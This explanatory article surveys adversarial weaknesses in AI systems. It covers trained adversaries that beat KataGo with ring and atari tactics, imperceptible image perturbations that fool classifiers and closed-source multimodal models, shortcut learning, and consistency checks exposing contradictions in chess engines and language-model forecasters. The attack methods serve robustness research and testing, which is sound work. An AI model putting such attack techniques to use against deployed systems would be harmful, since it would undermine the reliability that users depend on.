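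The atari adversary leads KataGo to build a long ring held together by bamboo joints. In a bamboo joint, two pairs of stones face each other across a narrow gap. The connection is normally strong, because if the opponent plays at one point in the gap, the player can connect at the other. The adversary surrounds the ring and then threatens one of the joints. KataGo could escape by capturing some of the adversary's loose stones, but it connects the joint instead, and the adversary captures the whole ring on the next move.

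This attack rarely worked with more search, winning only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. The other new adversary, which passes on its first few turns, saw its win rate fall from 91% at 512 visits to 5% at 4,096. The defence made attacks on a deeply searching KataGo harder to find. But the 42% result at 65,536 visits shows that such attacks exist, and it is hard to predict how soon more training would uncover others. The original cyclic adversary's success against strong search also came late and abruptly.

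Three of the attackers could still win with much less search than their victims. The attackers had originally used 600 visits against the victims' 512, so the team reran the games with less search for the gift adversary and the two new ones. These won between 55% and 91% of games with 64 visits, and between 13% and 29% with no search.

### Replacing the convolutional network

If the flaw came from the way convolutional networks pass information between neighbouring points, a different kind of network might not have it. A vision transformer divides the board into small patches, and each layer can combine information from distant patches. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research non-profit FAR.AI, where most of the team worked, explains that the researchers hoped such a network would cope better with patterns as large as a ring.

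Nobody had trained a strong Go program of this type through self-play, so Tseng and colleagues built one with 16 layers. It learned more slowly than a convolutional network and played worse with the same amount of search. They estimate it is slightly better at 65,536 visits than the best human has ever been, and a faster, somewhat weaker setup won two of three games against professionals.

The professional who beat the transformer used the Flying Dagger, a corner opening sequence known for being difficult. Early versions of KataGo also played this sequence badly, until its developers added positions from it to the training. The transformer's team had no access to those positions, and the transformer developed a similar weakness.

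The transformer also misjudged rings. The original adversary, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After fine-tuning, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand, and found this attack the easiest of the new ones to carry out.

Training the adversary took more than four times as much compute as training the transformer it attacked. Fine-tuning alone took 409 V100 days, compared with 563 to train the transformer. The result is strong evidence that transformers make the same inhuman blunder, but it doesn't show that a transformer trained at KataGo's scale could be attacked with little compute.

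### Which explanations survive

The transformer's losses rule out convolution as the sole cause. The adversary built to beat the transformer also beat a small convolutional network that the team had trained in much the same way for comparison, so it wasn't relying on a quirk of transformers.

A deeper transformer might do better, because recognising a large ring could take more than 16 layers. But if depth were the problem, small boards should be easier. The team constructed a ring on an 11-by-11 board in a position that Black was winning. With 512 search visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average. When the team swapped one stone to break the ring, the figure fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the transformer judged the original position correctly, so search could correct the error on a board this small.

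Wu's more specific idea, that the network counts liberties with a rule that works for lines and trees but not for loops, is harder to dismiss. A transformer can compare distant points, but nothing in its training requires it to, and a faulty rule would still give the right answer in almost every self-play game. Before anyone had run the test, Wu wrote in the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that a transformer "could go either way". Tseng and colleagues measured how their transformer played but did not determine how it judges whether a group is safe, so it may have learned a version of the same rule.

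Self-play is the remaining possible cause. Large, endangered rings are rare in self-play games, which would explain how the flaw arises in both kinds of network. The Flying Dagger fits the same pattern. Rarity doesn't explain why the flaw persists, however, because the nine-round defence made attacks with rings common in training and KataGo still failed on new variations. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program whose only opponent is identical to itself explores too little and settles into one way of judging groups. They reached this explanation by elimination and have not ruled out a more general limitation of neural networks. A direct test would be to train a Go program by another method, for example against a varied population of opponents, and then attack it.

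Another commenter on the forum post had predicted a cycle in which KataGo, unable to recognise rings in general, would learn to treat them as dangerous in one corner, then forget this when the attackers moved to another. The attackers did keep moving and reshaping their rings, but KataGo did not forget the old ones, probably because the games from every earlier round stayed in its training data. It seems to have learned to handle many specific rings without learning to recognise rings in general.

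### What the defences achieved

The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. The table below shows the computing used for each attack, including the training of any earlier adversary it started from, as a share of the computing used to train its target. The figure for the original attack is lower than the 14% given by Wang and colleagues because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of the computing used to train KataGo.

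| Target | Attack | Target's visits | Attack's win rate | Cost of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, undefended | original ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 network | fine-tuned ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 network | gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 network | narrow ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| May 2024 network | big ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 network | big ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
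| Network after nine rounds | last in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Network after nine rounds | atari | 512 | 81% | 5% |

The attacks on the defended networks that took the least compute to train stop working when KataGo searches deeply, and those that still work win less often than the original did. Counting all their training, the gift and atari adversaries took less compute than the original's 2,223 V100 days, while the ring adversaries in the table that win at 4,096 visits or more against defended networks took between 3,378 and 7,337. Adapting an existing adversary can take little extra compute. Fine-tuning the big-ring adversary took 293 V100 days, about 0.7% of the compute used to train the network it beat.

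Stopping a fixed attack takes even less compute. Over the nine rounds, the team spent 282 V100 GPU-days improving KataGo and 5,114 improving the adversaries, about 18 times as much. The team is therefore fairly hopeful that training on a large enough collection of attacks could make a Go program fully robust, if someone finds a faster way to produce varied attacks. They also suggest letting the program keep learning while it is in use, since every attack here could train without limit against an opponent that did not change.

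### KataGo since 2024

The tests ended with the May 2024 network. KataGo's developers began releasing larger and stronger networks that month, but the team's attack software couldn't run them without further work.

KataGo has since adopted transformers. Version 1.16.5, released as *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, added experimental support for training them, although the engine could not yet use the trained networks to play. The developers released transformer networks for play in the summer of 2026. The game-analysis service AI Sensei announced in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that it had switched to the strongest of them, and it reports significantly stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights.

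That claim is about ordinary games. Nobody appears to have published a test of the new networks against a trained attacker, so their resistance to rings and gifts is unknown. Tseng and colleagues discuss the nearest evidence, which comes from another team's hybrid of a convolutional network and a transformer. The hybrid handled a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but was still vulnerable.

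Shin Jin-seo's victory over KataGo in July 2026, with a head start of two stones, doesn't show how KataGo would cope with a ring either. Shin won the second game by 4.5 points after nearly five hours (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*) and the third by 11.5 (강). 羊城晚报 describes a conventional plan for the second game, in which Shin opened with the Flying Dagger to fill up part of the board early, then tried to protect the lead from the two stones. KataGo was not allowed to calculate during Shin's turns. Shin's narrow margins with a head start show how strong KataGo is in ordinary play.

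### Is KataGo superhuman?

Pelrine had defeated KataGo more than three years before PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called Shin the first human to do so. 천 more carefully described Shin as the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game. People who study Go programs disagree about how much Pelrine's wins should count.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* takes the position that a program isn't superhuman if strong amateurs can beat it. The post originally said that Go had been "unsolved", but its author changed this after readers objected that solving a game means working out perfect play.

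One critic in the discussion argued that the real winner was a computer, because an expensive training run had found the strategy and people were merely carrying it out. The post's author replied that chess players also prepare with computers, and that someone who used one to find a weakness in a favourite opening of Magnus Carlsen, and then won with it, would still have beaten Carlsen. The critic doubted that you would be the one winning if you could put millions of questions to a perfect simulation of Carlsen.

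The author partly agreed. If two silly opening moves made Carlsen play at random, using them wouldn't count as beating Carlsen at chess. The author thought the ring attack was different, because a player has to understand the idea and adapt it to each new position. Pelrine's experience supports this, since copying the shape of an attack often wasn't enough. But the author doubted that Carlsen has any flaw a generally weak player could exploit the way the adversary exploits KataGo.

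Wu's replies to the post covered the cause of the flaw, its presence in other Go programs and the early results of the new training, but not whether KataGo should be called superhuman.

Much of the disagreement comes from using "superhuman" for both average and worst-case performance. Tseng and colleagues distinguish the two by reserving "human-robust" for a system that is "not just sometimes but consistently superhuman". KataGo is superhuman on average, since it would beat any professional in an even match of ordinary Go. None of the versions they tested is human-robust, because an amateur who took over at the right moment could have stopped every one of these attacks.

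## Image classifiers: changes people do not see

Nine years before the work on KataGo, researchers found a comparable weakness in image classifiers. A change in pixel brightness too small for people to notice can be enough to fool a classifier, whereas fooling KataGo takes a hundred or more moves that anyone watching can see.

### The discovery

A good classifier should give the same label to two pictures that look identical to people. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues tested this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took pictures that a network had labelled correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched by computer for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network give that label. One of their networks was AlexNet, then among the best at ImageNet, a test in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories.

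Szegedy and colleagues' search succeeded for every picture they tried. They printed a random selection of altered photographs, all of which AlexNet labelled "ostrich". The average change was about 0.65% of the range from black to white, and people could hardly see it. They called such pictures adversarial examples. The term now covers any input that someone has altered on purpose to make a model err, usually in a way people would not notice or be misled by.

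Random noise did far less damage than adversarial changes. The team added so much noise to pictures of handwritten digits that people could barely read them, but a network still got 51% right. It got none of the adversarial digits right, although these were much less distorted. Adversarial examples made for one network also fooled some others, including networks trained on different pictures. Examples transferred between two small networks of different sizes caused errors 7% of the time in one direction and 20% in the other, while stronger random noise caused none.

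According to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), networks have since matched or passed people on ImageNet. Their greater accuracy did not remove the flaw. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The network labelled 94.1% of new photographs correctly, but only 0.7% when an attack could change each colour value by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. Someone who can name the object in a photograph would not rename it because of a change that small, so these errors are alien by the test used for KataGo.

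### How tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples mainly because they behave too linearly, and that even the simplest classifiers have the problem. Many researchers had first blamed the networks' complexity.

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose it chooses "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" if it is below. A picture has 10,000 pixels with brightness values from 0 to 1, and each pixel has a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who wants to lower the total darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the total by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but the 10,000 changes together lower it by 1. A picture of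 a cat that scored 0.6 now scores −0.4, so the classifier labels it "dog", even though each pixel's brightness changed by only 0.01.

If there are *n* inputs with an average weight of size *m*, moving each input by *ε* can shift the score by *ε* · *m* · *n*. The visibility of the change depends mainly on *ε*, but the shift in the score also grows with *n*. A common input size for ImageNet classifiers is 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or about 150,000 values, so many small changes can add up to a large shift.

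Random noise is much less harmful because most of its effects cancel out. If each of the 10,000 pixels moves by 0.01 in a random direction, the total typically shifts by about 0.01 instead of 1.

Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that neural networks, though not linear overall, behave almost linearly near any given picture, because designers choose components that make them easy to train. To test this, they calculated whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the network's error, then brightened or darkened every pixel by the same small amount, whichever would raise the error. This single-step method should work poorly if the network's response curves sharply. It changed the label that GoogLeNet, a strong ImageNet classifier, gave to a photograph, though no pixel changed by more than the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. On handwritten digits, they allowed a much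 larger change that still left the digits readable. Another network got 89.4% of these wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

The linear explanation is at best incomplete. It assumes that a network's response does not bend between a picture and its altered version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) located the bends exactly and found more of them in the adversarial direction than in random directions. Adding up many small effects may still be a fair approximation, since the one-step method works.

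The arithmetic also starts with the trained weights, so it doesn't explain why training makes them so easy to exploit, or what the network is responding to when it mistakes a cat for a dog. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a large enough network could represent a rule that resists small changes to the image. Ordinary training doesn't favor such a rule.

### Fragile patterns that carry real information

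*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that photographs contain faint patterns that people ignore but that help predict the label, and that tiny changes can reverse these patterns. Training a network only for accuracy does not favor ears and tails over such patterns. If the proposal is right, an adversarial change replaces real evidence for "cat" with real evidence for "dog", in a form that people don't use.

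They defined these patterns mathematically for a task with two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A feature *f* assigns a number to each picture *x*. It is useful if *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero on average, so high values tend to go with class +1 and low values with class −1. It is robust if this average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every picture. A non-robust feature helps on ordinary pictures but stops helping, or points to the wrong class, once the attacker makes those changes.

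In their main experiment, they started with an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 and assigned each class a wrong label by a fixed rule, so that, for example, every dog became a "frog". They then altered each image slightly until the network also gave it the wrong label. To a person, every label in the resulting training set looked wrong, with dogs labelled as frogs, frogs as horses, and so on. Finally, they trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

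The new network got 43.7% of the test right, when guessing would have scored 10%. If the alterations had meant nothing outside the first network, the new one should have learned to call dogs frogs and failed. It must have learned something about real frogs from the invisible changes, even though the visible content of every picture taught it the wrong answer. When the team picked the wrong labels at random, so that the visible content was uninformative rather than misleading, accuracy rose to 63.3%. A network trained on the original collection scored 95.3%. Crawford and colleagues later repeated both versions of the experiment and got 33.4% for the first and 62.0% for the one with random labels.

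The idea also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If the patterns are in the photographs, separately trained networks will tend to learn the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues compared five network designs. The designs that learned more from the mislabelled collection were also easier to fool with examples made for another network.

The online journal Distill published several replies. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that the version with random labels overstates how much classifiers learn from features people do not use, because the alterations can also add faint traces of features that people do use. These traces accounted for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team replied that this was why they had also assigned labels by a fixed rule. In that version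 the visible features favour the wrong label, so traces of them cannot explain the result.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, found that a network trained on unaltered photographs, all wrongly labeled, could still do well on the original test. Wallace concluded that the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues was a special case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues saw this as support for their view. A fairly accurate model might label a horse on grass "frog" because frogs often do appear against green backgrounds, and a second model trained on that mistake would learn this partly true link.

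The most important objection came from Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019). Nakkiran made adversarial examples that fooled one network but not a group of ten others trained in the same way. They fooled their target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary adversarial examples. When Nakkiran repeated the mislabelling experiment with them, the network trained on them classified only 2.5% of the normal test images correctly. These alterations contained nothing useful for recognising frogs and exploited faults in one particular network.

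Nakkiran also showed that such faults can arise where no fragile patterns exist. The task was to tell nearly black pictures from nearly white ones, and a tenth of the training labels were wrong. A simple rule could have withstood changes of up to 0.9, but a network trained until it memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01.

The original team agreed that both kinds of adversarial example exist and said they had never claimed otherwise. They argued that fixing the faults would leave the fragile patterns. Crawford and colleagues have since estimated how often each kind occurs by checking whether an alteration that fools one network also affects four others trained in the same way. When the attack on an undefended network could change each colour value by at most 1/255, about 64% of the successful alterations had little effect on the other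 networks, which suggests faults specific to the target. At 8/255, the figure was 0.2%. The account by Ilyas and colleagues therefore seems to fit most successful attacks of the size researchers usually test, but not the very smallest.

### Shortcuts in medical images

Fragile patterns are one case of what Geirhos and colleagues call shortcut learning, in which a network learns a rule that works on the usual test but fails when conditions change. Shortcuts can also be visible to people, and they cause errors even without an attacker. For example, the pneumonia program described earlier relied on the hospital's mark on an X-ray.

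Such a rule can score well even though it ignores the lungs. Suppose developers collect 1,000 scans from each of two hospitals. The first treats many seriously ill patients, and 400 of its scans show pneumonia, compared with 10 at the second. A program that reports pneumonia whenever it detects the first hospital's mark will find 400 of the 410 cases and classify 1,390 of the 2,000 scans correctly.

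More scans from the same two hospitals won't reveal the problem, but the shortcut stops working at a third hospital, where the mark is different or missing. Researchers exposed the real program by testing it at new hospitals, although different equipment or patients could also have caused its poor results there. The more specific evidence was that it could identify the hospital almost perfectly from the scan. A radiologist who changes jobs may need time to get used to new equipment but can still recognize pneumonia.

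Testing at another site can reveal a failure without access to the network's internals or a theory of what has gone wrong. But it works only if the new site differs in whatever misled the network. If a third hospital used the same mark and had equally ill patients, the network would pass there too.

### Whether people share the weakness

These alterations can also affect people. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues found that images altered to fool ordinary networks also misled people, but only when the viewers had limited time (recounted in Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*). In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues found that even when people looked carefully, their judgements shifted slightly in the same direction as the networks' errors.

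People can also partly predict the machines' mistakes. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical analysis, discusses an experiment in which people saw adversarial images and guessed which label a computer had given them. They did much better than chance on most of the images. This suggests that the alterations are sometimes meaningful to people, although guessing the computer's label is not the same as being fooled by the image.

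Attacked images seem to affect people more when the attacked network has been trained to resist such attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues attacked their own defended network on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, and showed people images that had fooled it. From this small study, they estimated that people would give the original label to only about 90% of all the attacked images. The other 10% or so no longer looked like the original object to people, even with extra time, so a network's failure to recognize it in those images is hardly an alien error.

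The gap between people and machines therefore looks like one of degree, but it is large. Under changes of the same size, people classify about 90% of these small pictures correctly, while the undefended network tested by Crawford and colleagues gets almost none right. The comparison somewhat favors people, because each attack is designed for a particular network, and nobody can run the same kind of search on a particular person's brain. Reznik and colleagues mention that individual people may have their own adversarial examples that no one has been able to find.

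### How robust current models are

Researchers usually measure a classifier's resistance to attack by its robust accuracy, the share of test pictures it labels correctly no matter which allowed change an attacker makes. A limit of 8/255 on these changes means no colour value may move by more than 8 of its 255 steps. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) notes that any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed where the known ones fail.

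Early figures for robust accuracy were often much too high. In 2020, Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that is now the standard test, and tried it on 49 published defences. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports that robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than claimed for all but one defence, and more than 30 percentage points lower for eight.

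The most successful defence is adversarial training, which also helped KataGo against known attacks. In an early test by Goodfellow and colleagues, it cut a network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training with random noise of the same size left the rate at 86% or more. The adversarially trained network was still very confident in its remaining mistakes.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models from a public leaderboard with ordinary models. The table shows some of those results, along with results for the most robust of four leading ImageNet classifiers that Reznik and colleagues studied. All the figures for performance under attack come from AutoAttack.

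| Model | Test pictures | Largest change | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most robust model (Bunzel) | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| Average of 98 defended models (Bunzel) | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| Most robust of four (Reznik and colleagues) | ImageNet | 4/255 | 79.7% | 62.3% |
| Average of 30 defended models (Bunzel) | ImageNet | 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

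These are large improvements on the near-zero scores of undefended networks, but even the best models fail on a quarter or more of the pictures. The defence also reduces accuracy on unaltered photographs, by an average of 8.5 percentage points for the 30 ImageNet models compared with undefended networks of the same design.

More computing alone is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on up to 300 million artificial pictures and reached 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. From the trend, they predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, which is about human level. Reaching that level with current methods would take roughly 10³⁰ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced AI chips. Better methods could reduce the computing needed, and the researchers matched the previous record with 20% less.

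Vision-language models, which handle images and text together, have the same weakness. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that a defended model kept 68.9% accuracy on photographs of pets at a perturbation size of 4/255. That test used only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, so the full set might have lowered the score.

Commercial models are vulnerable even to attackers who cannot see inside them. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) altered pictures to make a model mistake each one for a different picture chosen in advance. The attack succeeded 66.7% of the time on average against three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. The models' robust accuracy may have been below 33.3%, because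 some of the failed attacks may still have caused a different mistake.

Making a model resistant to tiny changes may not help it with other difficult images. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions, on naturally confusing photographs and on pictures containing misleading written words. Versions hardened against tiny changes could be more vulnerable to these images than ordinary versions were.

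Robust classifiers also do not necessarily sort images into categories as people do. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of four leading robust classifiers confidently disagreed, for example about whether something was a lion or a race car. They asked 60 people to choose between the same two labels. Each classifier agreed with people only about half the time on the pictures made to target it, even when all ten people who saw a picture gave the same answer.

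The two classifiers always disagreed, so their agreement with people had to average 50%. A classifier that classified the pictures as people do could still have scored about 86%, with the other scoring much lower, but none of the four scored that high. The researchers also tested 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to make the pictures. These agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Among the 17, there was no sign that the more robust classifiers agreed with people more often.

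## Chess engines and forecasters: finding errors through contradictions

Nobody can directly check a chess engine's judgement of a difficult position, because the best engines are stronger than any grandmaster and chess is far too large to solve. Software testers call this lack of a way to check answers the oracle problem. An image classifier is easier to check because people can see whether a picture shows a lion or a race car. Game results show whether a chess engine is strong overall, but not which of its evaluations were wrong.

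*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed finding a system's errors by comparing its answers with one another. Suppose a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup but only a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. A team must get through the group stage to win the tournament, so at least one forecast is wrong. A tester can tell this without knowing anything about Argentina's players.

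In general, the tester chooses inputs *x*₁, *x*₂, … that satisfy a relation *P*. Whenever *P* holds, the correct answers must satisfy another relation *Q*, so if the system's answers break *Q*, at least one of them is wrong. People need to be able to verify both relations, but not the individual answers.

### Four checks on a chess engine

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned through self-play. It scores each position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). They gave it 400 visits per position, which is enough for superhuman play, and ran four checks.

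The first check swaps White's and Black's positions. The player to move has the same problem as before, so the score should stay the same.

Another check rotates or reflects positions without pawns or castling, which makes no difference to the game. In other positions it usually does, because pawns move in only one direction and castling, a joint move of king and rook, depends on their starting squares. Positions without pawns or castling are rare in master games, so the researchers generated 200,000 at random. They compared each one with seven transformed versions and recorded the largest difference.

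Sometimes a player has only one legal move, for example when the king is in check and can escape to only one square. The evaluation should be the same before and after a forced move, since the player had no choice.

The last check compares Leela's evaluations before and after the move it recommends. An evaluation is meant to assume the best play by both sides, so the best move should leave it almost unchanged. A little drift is normal as the game nears its end.

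The table shows how often the evaluations differed by more than a given amount. All the checks except the one that turns the board used 400,000 positions from master-level games.

| Check | Differed by more than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board turned or reflected | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
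| Colours swapped | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, occurring in about 120 of 400,000 positions (0.03%). In the worst examples Fluri and colleagues show, rotating or reflecting the board changed a player's estimated chance of winning by up to 69 percentage points. In a position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because the move let White force checkmate.

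Strong human players also discover some of their blunders only after making them, so the rook move is not clearly an alien failure. Rating a position as far better than the same position turned around seems more alien, because it is hard to imagine a strong player doing this while knowing that the two are the same.

More search made Leela more consistent but, as with the ring attack in Go, did not eliminate the problem. With a single visit, which amounts to no search, 11.2% of recommended moves changed the evaluation by more than 0.25. The rate fell to 0.2% at 400 visits and 0.03% at 3,200. Going from 400 to 3,200 visits cut failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of the contradiction.

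Testing random positions is also an inefficient way to find rare failures. Fluri and colleagues tried a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered and recombined the positions with the largest contradictions. At 1,600 visits, 0.08% to 0.2% of the positions it examined had differences above 0.75, compared with 0.01% of random positions.

### Whether shallow search is to blame

Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. In *Metamorphic testing of chess engines*, Méndez, Benito-Parejo and colleagues (2023) used it to test Stockfish, widely considered the best chess engine, on more than 40,000 positions. Stockfish broke every relation they tested, including the one between a position and its reflection.

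In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) reproduced these results but concluded that the method is not yet effective at finding real faults in Stockfish. The original tests had stopped the search at a depth of ten plies, or five moves by each player, and many of the positions were random or artificial. Martin and colleagues interviewed four titled players, who all considered this depth too shallow for any purpose.

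Searching deeper did not always remove the contradictions. On the original collection of positions, contradictions between colour-swapped boards became more common at greater depth. But on 21,000 positions from real games, searched to 20 plies, contradictions of more than about a third of a pawn almost disappeared. The team also let Stockfish search a sample of 200 realistic positions for up to 15 minutes each, and in every case the contradictions stopped beyond some depth.

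Martin and colleagues traced most of the contradictions in shallow searches to the order in which Stockfish searches moves. It starts from a list of legal moves in an arbitrary order and uses early results to decide which lines it can skip. Reflecting the board changes the order of the list, so a short search may follow different lines. When they forced Stockfish to use matching move orders on the original and reflected boards, more than 95% of the differences at depth 10 disappeared in random positions and about 64% in positions from real games. They call this behaviour "a feature, not a bug", because a patch would slow Stockfish down without making it play better.

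Two equivalent boards have the same true value, so when Stockfish scores them differently, at least one score is wrong, whatever the cause. Martin and colleagues have good evidence that these errors seldom matter to someone analysing real games with a deep search. But their explanation is specific to Stockfish, and Leela searches differently. Many of Leela's contradictions occurred in positions from master games, when it was searching enough to play at a superhuman level. Fluri and colleagues did not trace the cause.

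### How a bettor profits from an impossible forecast

Forecasts are also hard to grade, because nobody knows the outcome in advance. Suppose a model gives event A a 60% chance and event B a 50% chance, but gives only a 40% chance that at least one of them happens. That last chance can't be lower than A's, because whenever A happens, at least one of them has happened. Given the first two forecasts, it must be between 60% (if B happens only when A does) and 100%.

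Suppose the model has to buy and sell tickets at these odds, each paying $1 if its event happens. A bettor sells the model a ticket on A for 60 cents and buys one on "A or B" from it for 40 cents, which leaves the bettor with 20 cents. If A happens, the bettor pays $1 on the first ticket and collects $1 on the second, for a profit of 20 cents. If only B happens, the bettor collects $1 and pays nothing, for a profit of $1.20. If neither happens, both tickets are worthless and the bettor keeps the 20 cents.

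A set of bets that makes money whatever happens is a Dutch book. According to Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the stated probabilities break the laws of probability. They measure a model's inconsistency by the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar of tickets:

max over *b* of min over *j* of Σᵢ *b*ᵢ · (*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ)

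Here *p*ᵢ is the stated probability of event *i*, and *M*ᵢⱼ is 1 if that event happens in outcome *j* and 0 otherwise. The bettor buys *b*ᵢ tickets on event *i*, where a negative number means selling, and the tickets bought and sold can add up to at most 1. In the example, the bettor does best by selling half a ticket on A and buying half a ticket on "A or B", which guarantees a profit of 10 cents. That profit matches the distance to the nearest set of forecasts without a contradiction, measured by the largest change to any one forecast. Changing all three forecasts to 50% would remove the contradiction and move none of them by more than 10 points.

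Language models have often made contradictory forecasts like this. Fluri and colleagues found that some of GPT-4's predictions of sporting records got worse in later years, which is impossible for a record. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested ten rules, including the one for "A or B". On questions from prediction websites, OpenAI's o1-mini broke that rule 48% of the time and gave incompatible answers to a question and its opposite 58% of the time. Both figures count only contradictions at least as bad as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite.

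Newer models still do this. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, for the chances that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges. The guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Randomness explained little of GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency, since 95% of its answers were identical across five attempts. Telling the model "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made its forecasts significantly less consistent.

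The number of contradictions also depends on how testers ask the questions. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about a stock into one request, GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions almost disappeared. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models did very well on two simple checks of the probabilities they gave to different outcomes of the same event. People's probability judgements are often inconsistent too, so a small contradiction between separate forecasts is not alien in itself.

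### Whether consistency predicts accuracy

Researchers usually measure a forecaster's accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

More consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate. In tests by Paleka and colleagues, the correlation between inconsistency, measured by a bettor's profit, and the Brier score was 0.62 for questions from prediction websites and 0.49 for questions based on news articles. The most informative rule was the one for conditional probability, which requires the chance of A times the chance of B given A to equal the chance of both. Its correlations were 0.92 and 0.71. The "A or B" rule was almost uninformative, with correlations of 0.14 and −0.24.

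Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between accuracy and consistency across their 15 models, although accuracy varied far less than consistency. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had six language models evaluate chess positions and compared their scores with Stockfish's. On four kinds of transformation, ranking the models by consistency gave the same order as ranking them by accuracy, except that the top two changed places. All six failed badly when the researchers turned pawnless boards around. Even the best model scored the original and turned positions within three pawns of each other in only 10.6% of pairs, and the models often declared the turned positions illegal.

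These correlations compare whole models, and Paleka and colleagues point out that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate. The correlations are a reason to prefer the more consistent of two forecasters when nobody can check the outcomes yet, but they are little help in judging whether any one forecast is right.

### Which answer is wrong

The forecasts for A, B and "A or B" can't all be right, but the contradiction doesn't show which to change. A and B might each have a true chance of 30%, or "A or B" might have a true chance of 80%. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, proved a general version of this for calibration, which means that events given a 60% chance happen 60% of the time. Contradictions can show that a group of answers is miscalibrated by at least a certain amount on average, but they can't show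 which questions the error comes from without further assumptions.

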